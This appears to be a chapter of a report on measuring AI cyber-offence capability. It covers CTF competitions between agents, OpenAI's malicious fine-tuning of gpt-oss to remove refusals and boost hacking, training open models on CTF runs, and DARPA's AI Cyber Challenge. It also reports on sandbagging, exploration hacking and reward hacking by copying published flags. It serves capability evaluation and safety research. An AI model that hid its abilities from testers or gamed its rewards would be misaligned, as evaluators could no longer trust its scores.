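An open competition can extend METR's suggestion of a second team to many teams. In March 2025 Palisade organised two competitions with Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking exercises, and invited anyone with an AI agent to enter. Each entrant in effect ran its own sprint, and then all of them faced the same unseen tasks.

The first competition, AI vs. Humans, ran for 48 hours from 14 March and had 20 challenges. All involved cryptography or reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code), and entrants could solve them entirely on their own computers. Palisade aimed to set the difficulty so that AI would solve about half, based on how its ReAct&Plan agent had done on older tasks of the same kind.

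That forecast was far too low. ReAct&Plan solved 14 challenges, and four of the seven agents solved 19. The best agent finished 20th of 403 registered teams, although only 158 of those teams solved anything. The table also includes the second competition, which took place a week later:

| Agent | AI vs. Humans, of 20 | Cyber Apocalypse, of 62 | Preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAI | 19 | 20 | About 500 hours on its own scaffold |
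| Palisade Claude Code | 19 | 5 | Standard coding agent with a CTF prompt |
| FCT | 19 | did not enter | Not stated |
| Imperturbable | 19 | did not enter | 17 hours |
| Cyagent | 18 | did not enter | Not stated |
| Project S1ngularity | 14 | did not enter | Not stated |
| Palisade ReAct&Plan | 14 | 2 | Scaffold from the InterCode work |
| Palisade Aider | did not enter | 3 | Not stated |

Accounts of the first event differ slightly. Hack The Box's *AI vs Human* (2025) counts eight AI teams, five of which solved 19 challenges. Anthropic reports that its entry solved 19, finished 30th overall and came fourth among the eight AI teams. That entry was almost certainly FCT, which also finished 30th and which Petrov and Volkov list as an entry from a leading AI developer. However, they place FCT third among the AI agents. The three accounts would be consistent if Petrov and Volkov's table left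 out one AI team that solved 19 challenges and finished ahead of FCT.

No AI team solved the last challenge, so the highest AI score was 19, and a much better scaffold could have shown its advantage only on that one task. The result therefore doesn't show that 483 of CAI's 500 hours were wasted. Imperturbable's developer also spent the 17 hours adapting other people's work, the EnIGMA scaffold and Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, mostly by changing prompts. The new instructions discouraged the model from guessing flags, made it inspect the task before planning and recommended tools that were easier for it to use. CAI's developers were instead building a general system that they would use in many other competitions.

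The unsolved challenge may not have been beyond the models either. About 14% of the participating human teams solved it, according to Anthropic. Hack The Box thought it might have required reading a running program's memory or untangling heavily disguised code, but had not confirmed either. If it required reading memory, the models might have needed only a suitable tool to solve it.

### The harder set

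Cyber Apocalypse, held from 21 to 26 March, was an established Hack The Box competition with a wider range of challenges and 8,129 human teams. Palisade invited the AI teams from the first event. Only CAI accepted, and Palisade entered three agents of its own. CAI finished 859th, ahead of about 90% of the field.

Palisade's version of Claude Code solved 19 of 20 challenges in one competition but only 5 of 62 in another. Petrov and Volkov explain that its scaffold could not interact with external machines, which about two-thirds of the 62 challenges required. METR would class this as a spurious failure, a fault in the tools that testers should repair before they draw any conclusion about the model. But the fault doesn't explain the whole result, because about 21 challenges should have been within the scaffold's reach and the agent solved only five.

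CAI's score of 20 is also too low, because its developers, at the Spanish company Alias Robotics, stopped it after three hours of a competition that lasted several days. By then it had captured 30 flags from 20 challenges, since some Cyber Apocalypse challenges had more than one flag. Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues (2025) report in *Cybersecurity AI* that it was in 22nd place at the time. They present the rise from 19 flags in the first event to 30 in the second, over equal three-hour periods, as evidence of rapidly growing capability. But the first event had only 20 challenges, so even a more capable CAI could not have reached 30 flags there.

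Petrov and Volkov used the Cyber Apocalypse data to estimate a time horizon. AI could solve challenges that took a median participant about an hour from first opening the challenge to submitting the flag. If the estimate included CAI's results, CAI's early stop probably made the time horizon too short.

### What the best of several teams can show

Each valid score is a level of performance that somebody reached. The best of them is therefore the tightest lower bound on achievable performance:

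$$L=\max(S_1,S_2,\ldots,S_m)$$

If Palisade had tested only ReAct&Plan, it would have reported 70% on the first set. The other teams raised the lower bound to 95%.

Several teams do better than one partly because a single oversight can ruin a score. Suppose success depends on one change to the scaffold, and each team has a 30% chance of thinking of it. A single team will probably miss it, but the chance that at least one of seven independent teams finds it is

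$$1-0.7^7\approx 92\%$$

Real teams are less independent than this. At least two of the seven agents in the first competition relied on Claude Code, so any weakness in that tool would have affected all of them.

Even a model's developer makes such oversights. In a 2025 competition on defending networks, Anthropic's researchers accidentally gave Claude an outdated version of the tool it used to run commands, which hindered its performance. In picoCTF, Claude progressed most slowly while a researcher was copying challenges into a chat window by hand, and did far better with access to Kali Linux.

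Luck can't explain the result here, although taking the top score also selects for luck, as it does when one team reports the best of several set-ups. An agent with a 70% chance of solving each challenge, the rate that ReAct&Plan achieved, would have less than a 1% chance of solving 19 or more, and four of the seven did so.

Teams can also tune an agent to the type of test. New challenges prevent teams from memorising answers, but they often know which categories to expect. Imperturbable, for example, had separate prompts for reverse engineering and cryptography. An organiser can check for both luck and tuning by rerunning the winning agent on new tasks. Cyber Apocalypse was a rough version of this check, but its challenges were so different that the drop in scores doesn't show how much of the earlier success came from tuning.

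Entrants choose their own models, which is a larger problem for measuring the elicitation gap. Petrov and Volkov's table does not list each agent's model, token use or cost. The 25-point difference between ReAct&Plan and the leaders therefore combines the effects of scaffold, model and budget. It shows how far one team's test fell short of what AI could do at the time. To estimate the gap for a particular model, an organiser would have to require every team to use that model.

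Rankings add more noise because they reward speed. Anthropic's entry started 32 minutes late because the researcher responsible was moving house. Anthropic estimates that it would otherwise have placed first among the AI teams. The delay lowered its rank but did not change its score of 19.

### Paying outsiders to elicit

Petrov and Volkov propose elicitation bounties, prizes for whoever gets the best performance from AI on a set of tasks. Organisers already hold hundreds of CTF competitions a year, so a sponsor would mainly need to fund AI tracks within them. Palisade's prizes totalled $7,500.

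That price looks low because it did not cover the cost of the work. According to Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, CAI won $750 for finishing first among the AI teams, or $1.50 for each of its 500 hours of development. Palisade benefited from work that the company behind CAI was doing for its own reasons. A sponsor who needs people to build something new for the occasion should expect to pay much more.

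The small prize also failed to attract most of the teams Palisade invited. Palisade expected start-ups that sell AI hacking services to welcome the publicity, but none of the nine it invited accepted and most did not reply. One start-up it had not invited, the developer of CAI, did volunteer. One of three invited research groups took part, as did one of two leading AI developers and three individual volunteers. Petrov and Volkov suspect that the start-ups either had specific customers and did not need public proof, or preferred to prove themselves in bug bounty programmes, where companies pay outsiders to report flaws.

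If the start-ups had better private scaffolds, the best score in the competition was further below achievable performance than one would expect from the number of entrants. Criminal groups and states may also have better tools, which they have good reason not to display. A bounty can raise the lower bound on achievable performance, but the lack of a higher score is weak evidence that nobody could achieve one.

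AISI has also offered to license scaffolding tools that improve agents' performance, alongside a bounty for new tests of autonomous AI systems. A tester who licenses a tool can run it on private tasks with a model and budget of their choice, which a competition score alone does not allow.

### Later competitions

Many more AI teams entered NeuroGrid, which Hack The Box ran in November 2025 with 36 challenges. According to Hack The Box's *AI-Augmented vs Human-Only Cybersecurity Performance Benchmark Report*, 120 AI teams attempted at least one challenge, and 33 of those solved none. Teams that solved at least one solved 27% of the challenges on average, and the best AI team solved 32 of the 36, or 89%. Together, the AI teams solved all but three challenges. The best human team solved all 36, so those three were solvable.

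A reader who had seen only a typical team's score would have badly underestimated the best team, which scored 62 points above the average. Elicitation does not account for the whole gap, since the teams used different models and some may barely have tried. People also supervised the agents, and some helped them.

One participant's record resembles the log of a sprint. 0ca (2025), in *Neurogrid CTF*, describes five stages of work by the developer of BoxPwnr, a scaffold for hacking agents:

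| Stage | Scaffold and model | New challenges solved | Running total, of 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BoxPwnr with a free Grok model | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | BoxPwnr with Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10 | 18 |
| 3 | Cursor with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and human guidance | 5 | 23 |
| 4 | Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 | 26 |
| 5 | Codex with GPT-5.1-Codex | 4 | 30 |

Stages 3 and 4 are the most useful for judging elicitation, because they used a model that had already worked on the competition with BoxPwnr. Switching the scaffold from BoxPwnr to Cursor (a code editor with a built-in AI agent) and then to Claude Code added eight solutions, 22% of the set. Some of these solutions may have come from the additional attempts or the human guidance. 0ca solved no challenges by hand but encouraged the agents to try something else when they gave up.

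0ca finished fifth and blamed limited money and time, as well as excessive caution. Based on earlier experience, 0ca had not expected language models to solve the hard challenges, so 0ca held back and tried Codex only on the last day. Codex then solved two hard challenges and two medium ones. A tester who underestimates a model may stop testing too soon and then take the low score as confirmation that the model is weak.

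Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues report that CAI won with 41 of 45 flags. After an earlier competition, its developers concluded that high rankings required about 48 hours of continuous work, so they improved the system's ability to recover from errors and keep track of its progress over long runs. This is a vendor's account of its own product, and because the competitions used different tasks, it can't show how many points those changes added.

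A competition also shows little if its tasks are far too hard or far too easy. In 2025, Anthropic entered Claude in PlaidCTF and the DEF CON qualifier, two of the hardest CTFs, and it solved nothing in either. A score of zero doesn't show whether the model lacked only one tool or was nowhere near a solution. By May 2026, AISI was finding that two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, solved nearly all of even the longest tasks in its regular series with a simple scaffold and a cap of 2.5 million tokens. Good and bad teams would get almost the same score on tasks like those.

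Teams that mix humans and AI agents are making newer competition results harder to use. Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* reports that 17 of the top 25 teams in Hack The Box's 2026 Global Cyber Skills Benchmark had registered an AI agent. The agents worked alongside strong human players, so a team's score shows little about what its agent could do alone.

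*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) describes a university competition in which people attempted 17 new challenges with help from an AI assistant. While they competed, the researchers ran several autonomous agents on the same challenges and gave them a separate scoreboard. Organisers who run the agents themselves can give every scaffold the same model and token budget, and differences in score would then measure elicitation much more directly.

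## Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as an upper estimate

Better prompts, tools and budgets leave the model unchanged. A team that can retrain the model can train it on hacking exercises, then add the same prompts, tools and budget. Training can also deal with failures that instructions often don't fix, such as stopping too soon. Training is therefore the strongest form of elicitation available, and OpenAI has used a trained model's score to estimate the most an attacker could get from a model.

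### Learning from examples and learning from rewards

In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from demonstrations, which are records of someone completing similar tasks. The training adjusts the weights θ to make each demonstrated response *y* to a task *x* more probable:

$$\max_\theta \sum_{(x,y)} \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

Here π<sub>θ</sub>(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the model gives that response.

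Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrations. The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and the training makes the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more probable. The aim is to maximise the average reward *R*:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[R(y)\right]$$

In reinforcement learning, the model learns only from responses it generates itself. It can discover methods that no demonstrator would have shown it, but only if it happens to try them.

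The results of reinforcement learning depend heavily on the grader. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) describes the simplest case, in which software checks each answer exactly and scores it 1 if correct and 0 otherwise. Researchers call training on such scores reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Hacking exercises suit this method well because the flag, a long secret string, is very hard to guess, so a model that submits the correct one has nearly always succeeded. As Wei and colleagues argue, many real attacks give an equally clear signal.

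The reward is only nearly certain because an agent can also copy the flag from a published solution, and training would then reinforce copying. This is an example of reward hacking, which means earning a reward without doing the task as intended. *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (2026) compares several reward designs, partly to avoid this problem.

A bigger difficulty is that the reward does not distinguish one failed attempt from another. A model that solves a task once in 1,000 attempts will fail 16 in a row about 98% of the time, and then it has no success to learn from. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) calls this the main open problem in training such agents, because successful attacks are rare in realistic settings. One remedy is to start with supervised fine-tuning, so that the model succeeds often enough for reinforcement learning to work.

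### OpenAI's attempt to turn gpt-oss into a better hacker

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model with public weights. Anyone could then retrain it, so a test of the version trained to refuse harmful requests would have shown little about the risk. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* how OpenAI tried, before the release, to make the model as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. They call this malicious fine-tuning.

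The team imagined an attacker who could not have built a model like gpt-oss from scratch but had technical expertise, good reinforcement learning software, the ability to collect training data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. To simulate this attacker, the team applied OpenAI's most effective training methods to a nearly finished version of the larger gpt-oss model.

The team first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero without harming its general abilities. It then used reinforcement learning to train the model on 264 CTF challenges at high-school, university and unclassified levels. The model had a terminal with security tools and could browse the web. To stop the model from looking up solutions, the team blocked every website it found that contained them, as well as any page that showed the flag.

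The team kept three sets of tasks out of training. It used one of them, Cybench, to decide when to stop training, which slightly inflates the trained model's Cybench score. It used the other two, a set of professional-level CTFs and a set of five simulated networks (four rated easy and one medium), only for the final test.

The training achieved very little:

| Method | Result on hacking tasks |
|---|---|
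| Reinforcement learning on CTFs | Slightly higher score on professional CTFs, within the margin of error |
| Web browsing | The trained model made no attempt to browse in 74% of runs, and browsing helped in 4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on successful runs by a forerunner of OpenAI's o3 | No improvement |
| Proposing several next steps and choosing the best | Minor improvement |
| Repeating whole attempts | An estimated 367 attempts to reach 75% on professional CTFs |

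The last figure comes from a curve that Wallace and colleagues fitted to the results for smaller numbers of attempts:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^{k^{\alpha}}$$

With α equal to 1, this is the ordinary formula for independent attempts. A smaller α means that repeated attempts tend to fail in the same way. For example, a hypothetical model that solves 20% of tasks on one attempt would reach 75% in seven independent attempts, but with α at about 0.31 it would need 367. This extrapolation depends on the formula. Wallace and colleagues think that a well-funded attacker working on a private copy of a program might manage that many attempts, but that the number would probably deter one who has to stay unnoticed on a live system.

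Training helped much more in biology than on the hacking tests, mainly because the model stopped refusing and learned to use the browser better. The original model had never refused on the hacking tests, and browsing was of little use there. Gpt-oss had also been through extensive reinforcement learning on general tasks before the team began.

However, some of the remaining failures look repairable. The model misjudged the time limits of its tools, wasted time on slow commands, made formatting errors in its tool calls and abandoned promising approaches. Palisade fixed several such problems in the InterCode scaffold and solved dozens more tasks. Wallace and colleagues used basic scaffolds and acknowledge that more elaborate ones might have raised the score. They also acknowledge that their training set was small and included no previously unknown flaws in real software, and that an attacker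 could restore knowledge that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. The study is therefore good evidence that this particular training added little, but weaker evidence that gpt-oss could not have done much better.

The simulated networks add almost nothing to the evidence. Every model scored zero on them unless it received hints, so a modest improvement would not have shown up in the scores.

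### The comparison with o3

OpenAI compared the trained gpt-oss with o3, a closed model it had already released. OpenAI's policy on severe risks, the Preparedness Framework, defines a "High" level at which a model would significantly increase the risk of severe harm through existing routes. OpenAI had judged o3 well below that level in hacking. Every version of gpt-oss scored below o3 on the CTFs, and both models scored zero on the networks without hints. If the most dangerous version of gpt-oss that OpenAI could make was weaker than o3, and o3 was below High, then gpt-oss should be below High too.

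Unequal effort does little to weaken this reasoning, because gpt-oss was specially trained in hacking and o3 was not. But the reasoning depends on OpenAI's judgement of how dangerous o3 was. If better elicitation had shown o3 to be more dangerous, a score below o3's would have been less reassuring.

The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights, although Wallace and colleagues say the study alone doesn't establish the level of risk. They also warn against relying only on comparisons with existing models, because small increases in risk from successive releases could add up to a dangerous level.

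They acknowledge feedback from outsiders including the researcher Daniel Kang, METR, and SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks. That doesn't show whether any of them agreed with the conclusions. SecureBio also worked with OpenAI on additional tests, but these covered biology, and OpenAI produced the hacking scores itself.

A year later, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) identified no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such tests before release. Nearly all other evidence on training models to hack comes from smaller models.

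### Training open models on hacking exercises

A team at Amazon Web Services and Monash University produced demonstrations in two ways. One, described in *Cyber-Zero* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025), started from 6,188 write-ups in which competitors explain how they solved a CTF challenge. The challenges were often no longer available, so the team had one language model play the competitor and another play the computer. The second model could see the write-up and gave hints when the first got stuck. After filtering, this produced 9,464 simulated runs that ended with the right flag.

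In *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*, Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) used real exercises instead. They automatically rebuilt 658 old challenges from an online archive in half a second each on average, compared with up to an hour for an expert. Two open-weight models, DeepSeek-V3-0324 and Qwen3-Coder, solved 274 of them, sometimes with hints from write-ups. The team kept at most two successful runs per challenge, which left 486 runs.

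Both projects then trained the same Qwen3 models by supervised fine-tuning and tested them on the same 323 tasks with the same scaffold. The sizes in the table are in parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model's weights:

| Model and test | Before training | After CTF-Dojo (486 runs) | After Cyber-Zero (9,464 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion, all tasks | 13.3% | 18.9% | 23.2% |
| 14 billion, all tasks | 20.1% | 25.7% | 29.1% |
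| 32 billion, all tasks | 22.0% | 31.9% | 33.4% |
| 32 billion, InterCode-CTF | 65.9% | 83.5% | 82.4% |
| 32 billion, NYU CTF Bench | 4.7% | 10.4% | 13.5% |
| 32 billion, Cybench | 5.0% | 17.5% | 17.5% |

These are single-attempt scores with the same scaffold before and after training, so the difference is a fair measure of what training added. For the largest model, it is about ten points. The large relative gain on Cybench amounts to only five more tasks solved, from two to seven. The baselines are slightly uncertain because the two papers give identical scores before training, although Cyber-Zero measured one run per task and CTF-Dojo reports sampling three. CTF-Dojo probably took its baseline scores from Cyber-Zero.

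With the largest model, Cyber-Zero used 19 times as many training runs as CTF-Dojo and solved five more tasks. The gain may be small because Cyber-Zero's simulated runs improve a model less than CTF-Dojo's real ones, rather than because training had reached a plateau. Within CTF-Dojo, the largest model's score rose almost linearly with the number of training runs and had not flattened at 486. More real runs would probably have raised it further.

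The team removed from the training data challenges and write-ups that overlapped with the test tasks. But the tasks were public exercises of a familiar type, and Qwen3's original training data may have included some of them. Lee and colleagues found lower scores in live competitions, which suggests that gains on old exercises may not carry over fully to new ones.

Training on a related skill can make a model worse at hacking. SWE-agent-LM-32B, a version of Qwen2.5 trained to repair software, solved 12.7% of the hacking tasks, compared with 23.2% for Qwen2.5 without that training. It reached 26.3% after training on the Cyber-Zero runs. Training on too narrow a set of challenges can also lower scores. When Zhuo and colleagues used only a tenth of their challenges, the 14-billion-parameter model's score on InterCode-CTF fell slightly, from 60.4% to 58.2%, whereas the full set raised it to 73.6%.

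Work published in 2026 has moved towards reinforcement learning. *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* trains a small model for one skill, gaining administrator rights on a Linux machine. It begins with supervised fine-tuning and finds that demonstrations with open-ended exploration and recovery from mistakes seem to help more than those produced by a model that already knew the solution. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* reports that a 4-billion-parameter model trained with a verifiable reward succeeded 95.8% of the time within 20 rounds, close to Anthropic's Opus, at less than a hundredth of the running cost. The task and the 20-round limit suggest that this may be the agent from the first paper. The survey attributes such gains mainly to the design of the reward.

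*Trident* (2026) compares prompting with training more directly, in simulated networks guarded by automated defenders. With carefully developed prompts, a 7-billion-parameter model only partially got past the defenders, and reinforcement learning then improved its results substantially. Even before reinforcement learning, the model beat GPT-4o in several settings, but the researchers attribute this to building their scaffold around the smaller model.

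Both successes involve narrow skills or simulations that a model can practise repeatedly. OpenAI trained gpt-oss on a much wider range of challenges, and the model already had far more practice in using tools. These differences may explain why a small open model can gain so much from training while gpt-oss gained almost nothing.

### Learning from its own successes

The demonstrations for Cyber-Zero and CTF-Dojo mostly came from larger models. As one of the five kinds of effort in their study, Wei and colleagues tested whether a model could improve without a larger model's demonstrations. They ran Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct once on their 54 development tasks, kept the 33 runs that found the flag, and trained the model on them.

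After five passes through the 33 runs, the model did better than the original on the 36 test tasks, however many attempts it had. After ten passes, it did better on a single attempt at the development tasks, but with many attempts it scored lower on both sets. Longer training had made its attempts more alike, so extra attempts produced fewer new solutions.

Training can therefore raise a model's score with one attempt per task but lower it with several. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving each task, and training makes it always solve 60% of the tasks and never solve the rest. Its score rises from 50% to 60% with one attempt, but falls from about 97% to 60% with five. An attacker would prefer the trained model for a single attempt but the original if they could retry freely.

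Training does not always have this effect. The Cyber-Zero models stayed ahead of their untrained versions at every number of attempts up to five, the most that Zhuo and colleagues tested. This may be because Cyber-Zero used far more varied runs and made only two passes through them.

Wei and colleagues add that self-training takes a lot of computing before the attack begins, because the attacker has to gather practice tasks and try several settings. On their small budget, methods used during the attack worked better when the attacker could retry.

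### The argument that a trained score is a bound

A score that other people could reach, *S*\*(*a*), is hard to estimate because nobody knows what they will try. The argument for using a trained model's score in its place is that

$$S_{\text{trained}} \ge S^{*}(a)$$

if five things are true:

- The team has at least as much money, skill and data as the actor *a*.
- The training tasks draw on the same abilities as the test tasks.
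- The demonstrations or rewards favour the best performance of which the model is capable.
- The training is effective enough to bring that performance out.
- The team tests the trained model with a scaffold and a number of attempts as good as the actor's.

Researchers can check several of these premises on models whose abilities they have hidden themselves, since they know what those models can do. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They then tried to recover the full performance through further training without the password, and compared the result with the score the models get with the password. The tasks covered programming, mathematics, multiple-choice questions, criticism of faulty code and an artificial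 task, but not hacking.

No password experiment can test whether the team training a model is as capable as an attacker. For gpt-oss, a company with some of the world's best training methods stood in for an attacker with a budget of about a million dollars or more. That substitution seems safe for most criminals, but less so for a state with private collections of software flaws, since the training data contained no such collections. CTF-Dojo has a similar weakness. Its team left out runs by OpenAI and Anthropic models because of restrictions on using them to train other models. Attackers would have no reason to respect those restrictions, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 39% on the test tasks, compared with 30.3% for DeepSeek-V3-0324.

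In the password experiments, training on one easily recognisable kind of problem also unlocked good performance on other kinds, and sometimes even abilities locked with a different password. This is encouraging but may not be enough. Redwood Research explains that if ten dangerous tasks are split at random into five for training and five for testing, the one that matters most may be only in the test set, and a model that deliberately fails just that task would go on failing it. Even without deception, practice on one skill can carry over poorly to another, as the software-repair model shows.

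Greenblatt and colleagues found that demonstrations from a weaker model, Llama 7B, raised the locked models above Llama's own level but never to their full ability, however many demonstrations they used. Correct demonstrations could also fall short. In the code-criticism task, expert answers left the score far below the maximum, while the unlocked model's own answers brought it very close. The model had probably developed its own approach, which it could not learn by copying someone else's.

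Training on hacking demonstrations may also limit a model to roughly the skill of whoever produced them. The 32-billion-parameter CTF-Dojo model scored 31.9%, only just above the better of the two models whose demonstrations it was trained on. Human demonstrations could even make a model worse, because Redwood Research notes that AI agents often work best in ways that people would not choose. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, agents checked their score about eight times as often as human experts did. Reinforcement learning that rewards capturing the flag avoids this problem because any method that works earns the reward.

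In several password experiments, training on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden ability on tasks with long answers, while multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations. When the researchers had no good demonstrations and could only grade answers, simple reinforcement learning still recovered most of the ability, provided the weak answers it started from were good enough. If they were too poor, the model rarely produced anything worth rewarding.

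A capable model might also avoid its best strategies on purpose so that training never rewards them, which is called exploration hacking. Redwood Research suggests that testers could often counter this by telling the model which strategy to try and checking that it does. That works only if the testers can think of the strategy, which is harder when the model has abilities they lack.

Hacking also takes more steps than the password tasks. A run may take dozens and fail because of one mistake, so a handful of demonstrations is less likely to be enough. CTF-Dojo's scores were still rising with 486 runs of training data, so training on that many cannot have shown the model's full potential.

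Greenblatt and colleagues state that fine-tuning doesn't show how much a model would gain from tools or a better scaffold. A team has to add those separately, and OpenAI did so only to a limited extent. The number of attempts can also change which model scores higher. When given many attempts, the original model did better than the one Wei and colleagues trained for ten passes, so the trained model's score in that setting is not an upper bound on what the original could do.

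Redwood Research points out that researchers using the password method deliberately built the weakness into the models, and a model that underperforms for other reasons may respond differently to training. Greenblatt and colleagues partly answered this objection by hiding abilities in several ways, including in models trained from scratch, and got broadly similar results. The method also can't test for an ability that nobody has observed.

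Nearly all of these failures make the trained score too low, so it is better described as a high estimate than as an upper bound. How high the score is depends on how hard the team tried.

### When training teaches something new

Training can also produce an overestimate, because it may give the model a skill it did not have. The trained model's score then overstates what someone could get by prompting the original. Greenblatt and colleagues illustrate the difference with translation. A prompt that asks a model to imitate a professional translator draws on an ability the model already has, while a prompt that includes a French-English dictionary supplies the ability. Training on thousands of hacking runs can likewise supply an ability the original model lacked.

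The amount of training data needed is a clue to whether fine-tuning brought out a hidden ability or taught a new one. If the ability was only hidden, a few examples should bring out most of it, as in the password experiments. The steady rise in CTF-Dojo's scores looks more like learning. The 33 runs in Wei and colleagues' study are harder to interpret, although the model had already succeeded in every one of them.

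Testers can reduce how much the training teaches the model by making the training tasks less like the test tasks, but Redwood Research warns that this risks leaving a hidden weakness in place. If the training does overstate the model's abilities, that matters only when assessing actors who can't retrain the model themselves.

### Who can use the method

Developers can use fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on any of their own models, but outside testers need the developer's cooperation to do so on a closed model. For a closed model, the result mainly shows what the few outsiders able to retrain it could achieve.

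Anyone with suitable hardware can fine-tune an open-weight model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that malicious users can do this for harmful purposes or to undo the model's safety training, although many lack the skill or the incentive. Costs range from less than $36 of computing in Wei and colleagues' small experiment to the $1 million or more that OpenAI assumed its attacker could spend.

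The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that developers need to test models with hostile fine-tuning before releasing their weights, because ordinary tests give only a lower limit on the worst case. It also lists changes that fine-tuning tests can miss, including merging the model with another, editing its weights directly and steering its internal activity while it runs. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* treats how to choose which changes to test as an unsolved problem and notes that few tools exist for doing so.

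## What heavily engineered hacking systems show about headroom

Most of the agents described so far are one model in a loop with a terminal. Some teams have spent months or years building much larger systems around similar models, and these systems have found flaws in widely used software. If such a system does far better than a plain scaffold with the same model, the plain scaffold's score is far below what the model can achieve. But large systems also contain conventional security tools, which can find some flaws without a language model.

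### What the extra machinery does

A cyber reasoning system is a large automated system that finds, proves or repairs software flaws. Its main conventional tool is usually a fuzzer, a program that runs the target on huge numbers of slightly altered inputs and records which ones make it crash. Fuzzers are fast and cheap to run, but they work poorly on programs that accept only a complicated format such as PDF, because random changes to a valid file rarely produce another valid one.

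A language model can read the target's code, work out the input format and write a script that generates valid inputs. The fuzzer then varies those inputs. If they don't reach part of the code, the system identifies that part for the model, which writes new inputs for it. If an input from the model nearly triggers a flaw, the fuzzer may turn it into one that causes a crash.

Other tools analyse the program without running it, for example by listing every place where it calls a risky function. Agents can then investigate many of these places in parallel. The system checks their claims automatically by rerunning each input to confirm the crash and testing whether a proposed repair compiles, stops the crash and leaves the rest of the program working. These checks make heavy spending worthwhile because the system can try thousands of ideas and keep the few that work.

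### When a success is evidence of an elicitation gap

A good result from such a system shows that a plain test underestimated the model only if four conditions hold:

- The plain and the elaborate set-up use the same model.
- They attempt the same tasks, or comparable ones.
- The testers report what each set-up cost.
- A further run without the language model shows what the other tools achieve on their own.

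Call the three scores *S*<sub>plain</sub>, *S*<sub>full</sub> and *S*<sub>tools</sub>. The apparent elicitation gap and the model's contribution to the full system are then

$$\text{gap}=S_{\text{full}}-S_{\text{plain}}\qquad\text{contribution}=S_{\text{full}}-S_{\text{tools}}$$

Suppose a plain agent finds 10 of 100 flaws, conventional tools alone find 60, and the full system finds 65. The full system beats the plain agent by 55 flaws, but the model adds only 5 to what the tools find without it. Testing the tools alone matters less if the plain agent has the same tools as the full system, because the tools then can't explain the difference in results.

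### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, held the final of its two-year AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025. Seven teams entered systems that had to find and repair flaws in real open-source software. The organisers had planted most of these flaws. The rules banned human help and rewarded speed and accuracy, according to Trail of Bits (2025), the company that came second.

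In *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) analysed the final using the teams' code and the organisers' records. Many of these researchers work at Georgia Tech, which helped build the winning system, Atlantis. The systems ran for about 143 hours on 53 projects, and each team could spend up to $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models. Atlantis combined several independent methods of finding flaws with eight repair agents of different designs.

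Together, the seven systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and repaired 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). At the semi-final a year earlier, the figures were 37% and 25%. By DARPA's count, the systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted and repaired 11 of them. Zhang and colleagues count 25 such flaws and 12 repairs, probably because their analysis came after the organisers had examined more of the reports.

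DARPA puts the average cost at about $152 per task. A task was any successful proof, repair, assessment of a bug report or set of linked findings, according to Trail of Bits' *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*. Total spending was $359,000, which implies about 2,360 successful tasks, but comes to about $5,000 for each of the 72 different flaws in DARPA's count. The cost per flaw is high partly because several teams often paid to find the same one. Language models accounted for $82,000, or 23% of the total.

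### How much of the work the language models did

Zhang and colleagues ran a fuzzer taken from Atlantis by itself, three times, for up to six hours each, on the parts of the software that contained planted flaws. This is close to running the seven systems without their language models, which they did not do. For repairs, they tested two simple agents, one of them Claude Code, both with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each agent received an input that triggered the flaw and had three runs.

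| | Simple method alone | Seven systems together | Only the systems | Only the simple method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws found | 34 | 54 | 22 | 2 |
| Flaws repaired | 36 | 43 | 16 | 9 |

(The 2 follows from the other figures in its row.) The fuzzer could therefore have found 32 of the 54 flaws without any AI. It found 30 of 40 flaws in C programs but only 4 of 23 in Java programs, where inputs have to meet more complicated rules. Zhang and colleagues credit language models with most of the 22 additional finds. One team added only language models to ordinary parallel fuzzing, and its system found several flaws that the fuzzer missed. In 15 of the 22 cases, the task also gave the systems a major clue by showing them a recent change to the code that contained the flaw.

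The teams' scores are mixed evidence of how much language models contributed. BugBuster, the system with the second-highest score for finding flaws, relied mainly on fuzzing and used language models only in supporting roles. But its rivals lost points because they broke down, and two of the best stopped working partway through the final. Nearly all the Java flaws came up early, while most systems were still running, and the security company Theori, whose system relied heavily on language models, scored highest on them. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON*, Theori's leader told reporters that the system would still function without its non-AI part. Testing it that way would have given a score closer to *S*<sub>plain</sub>.

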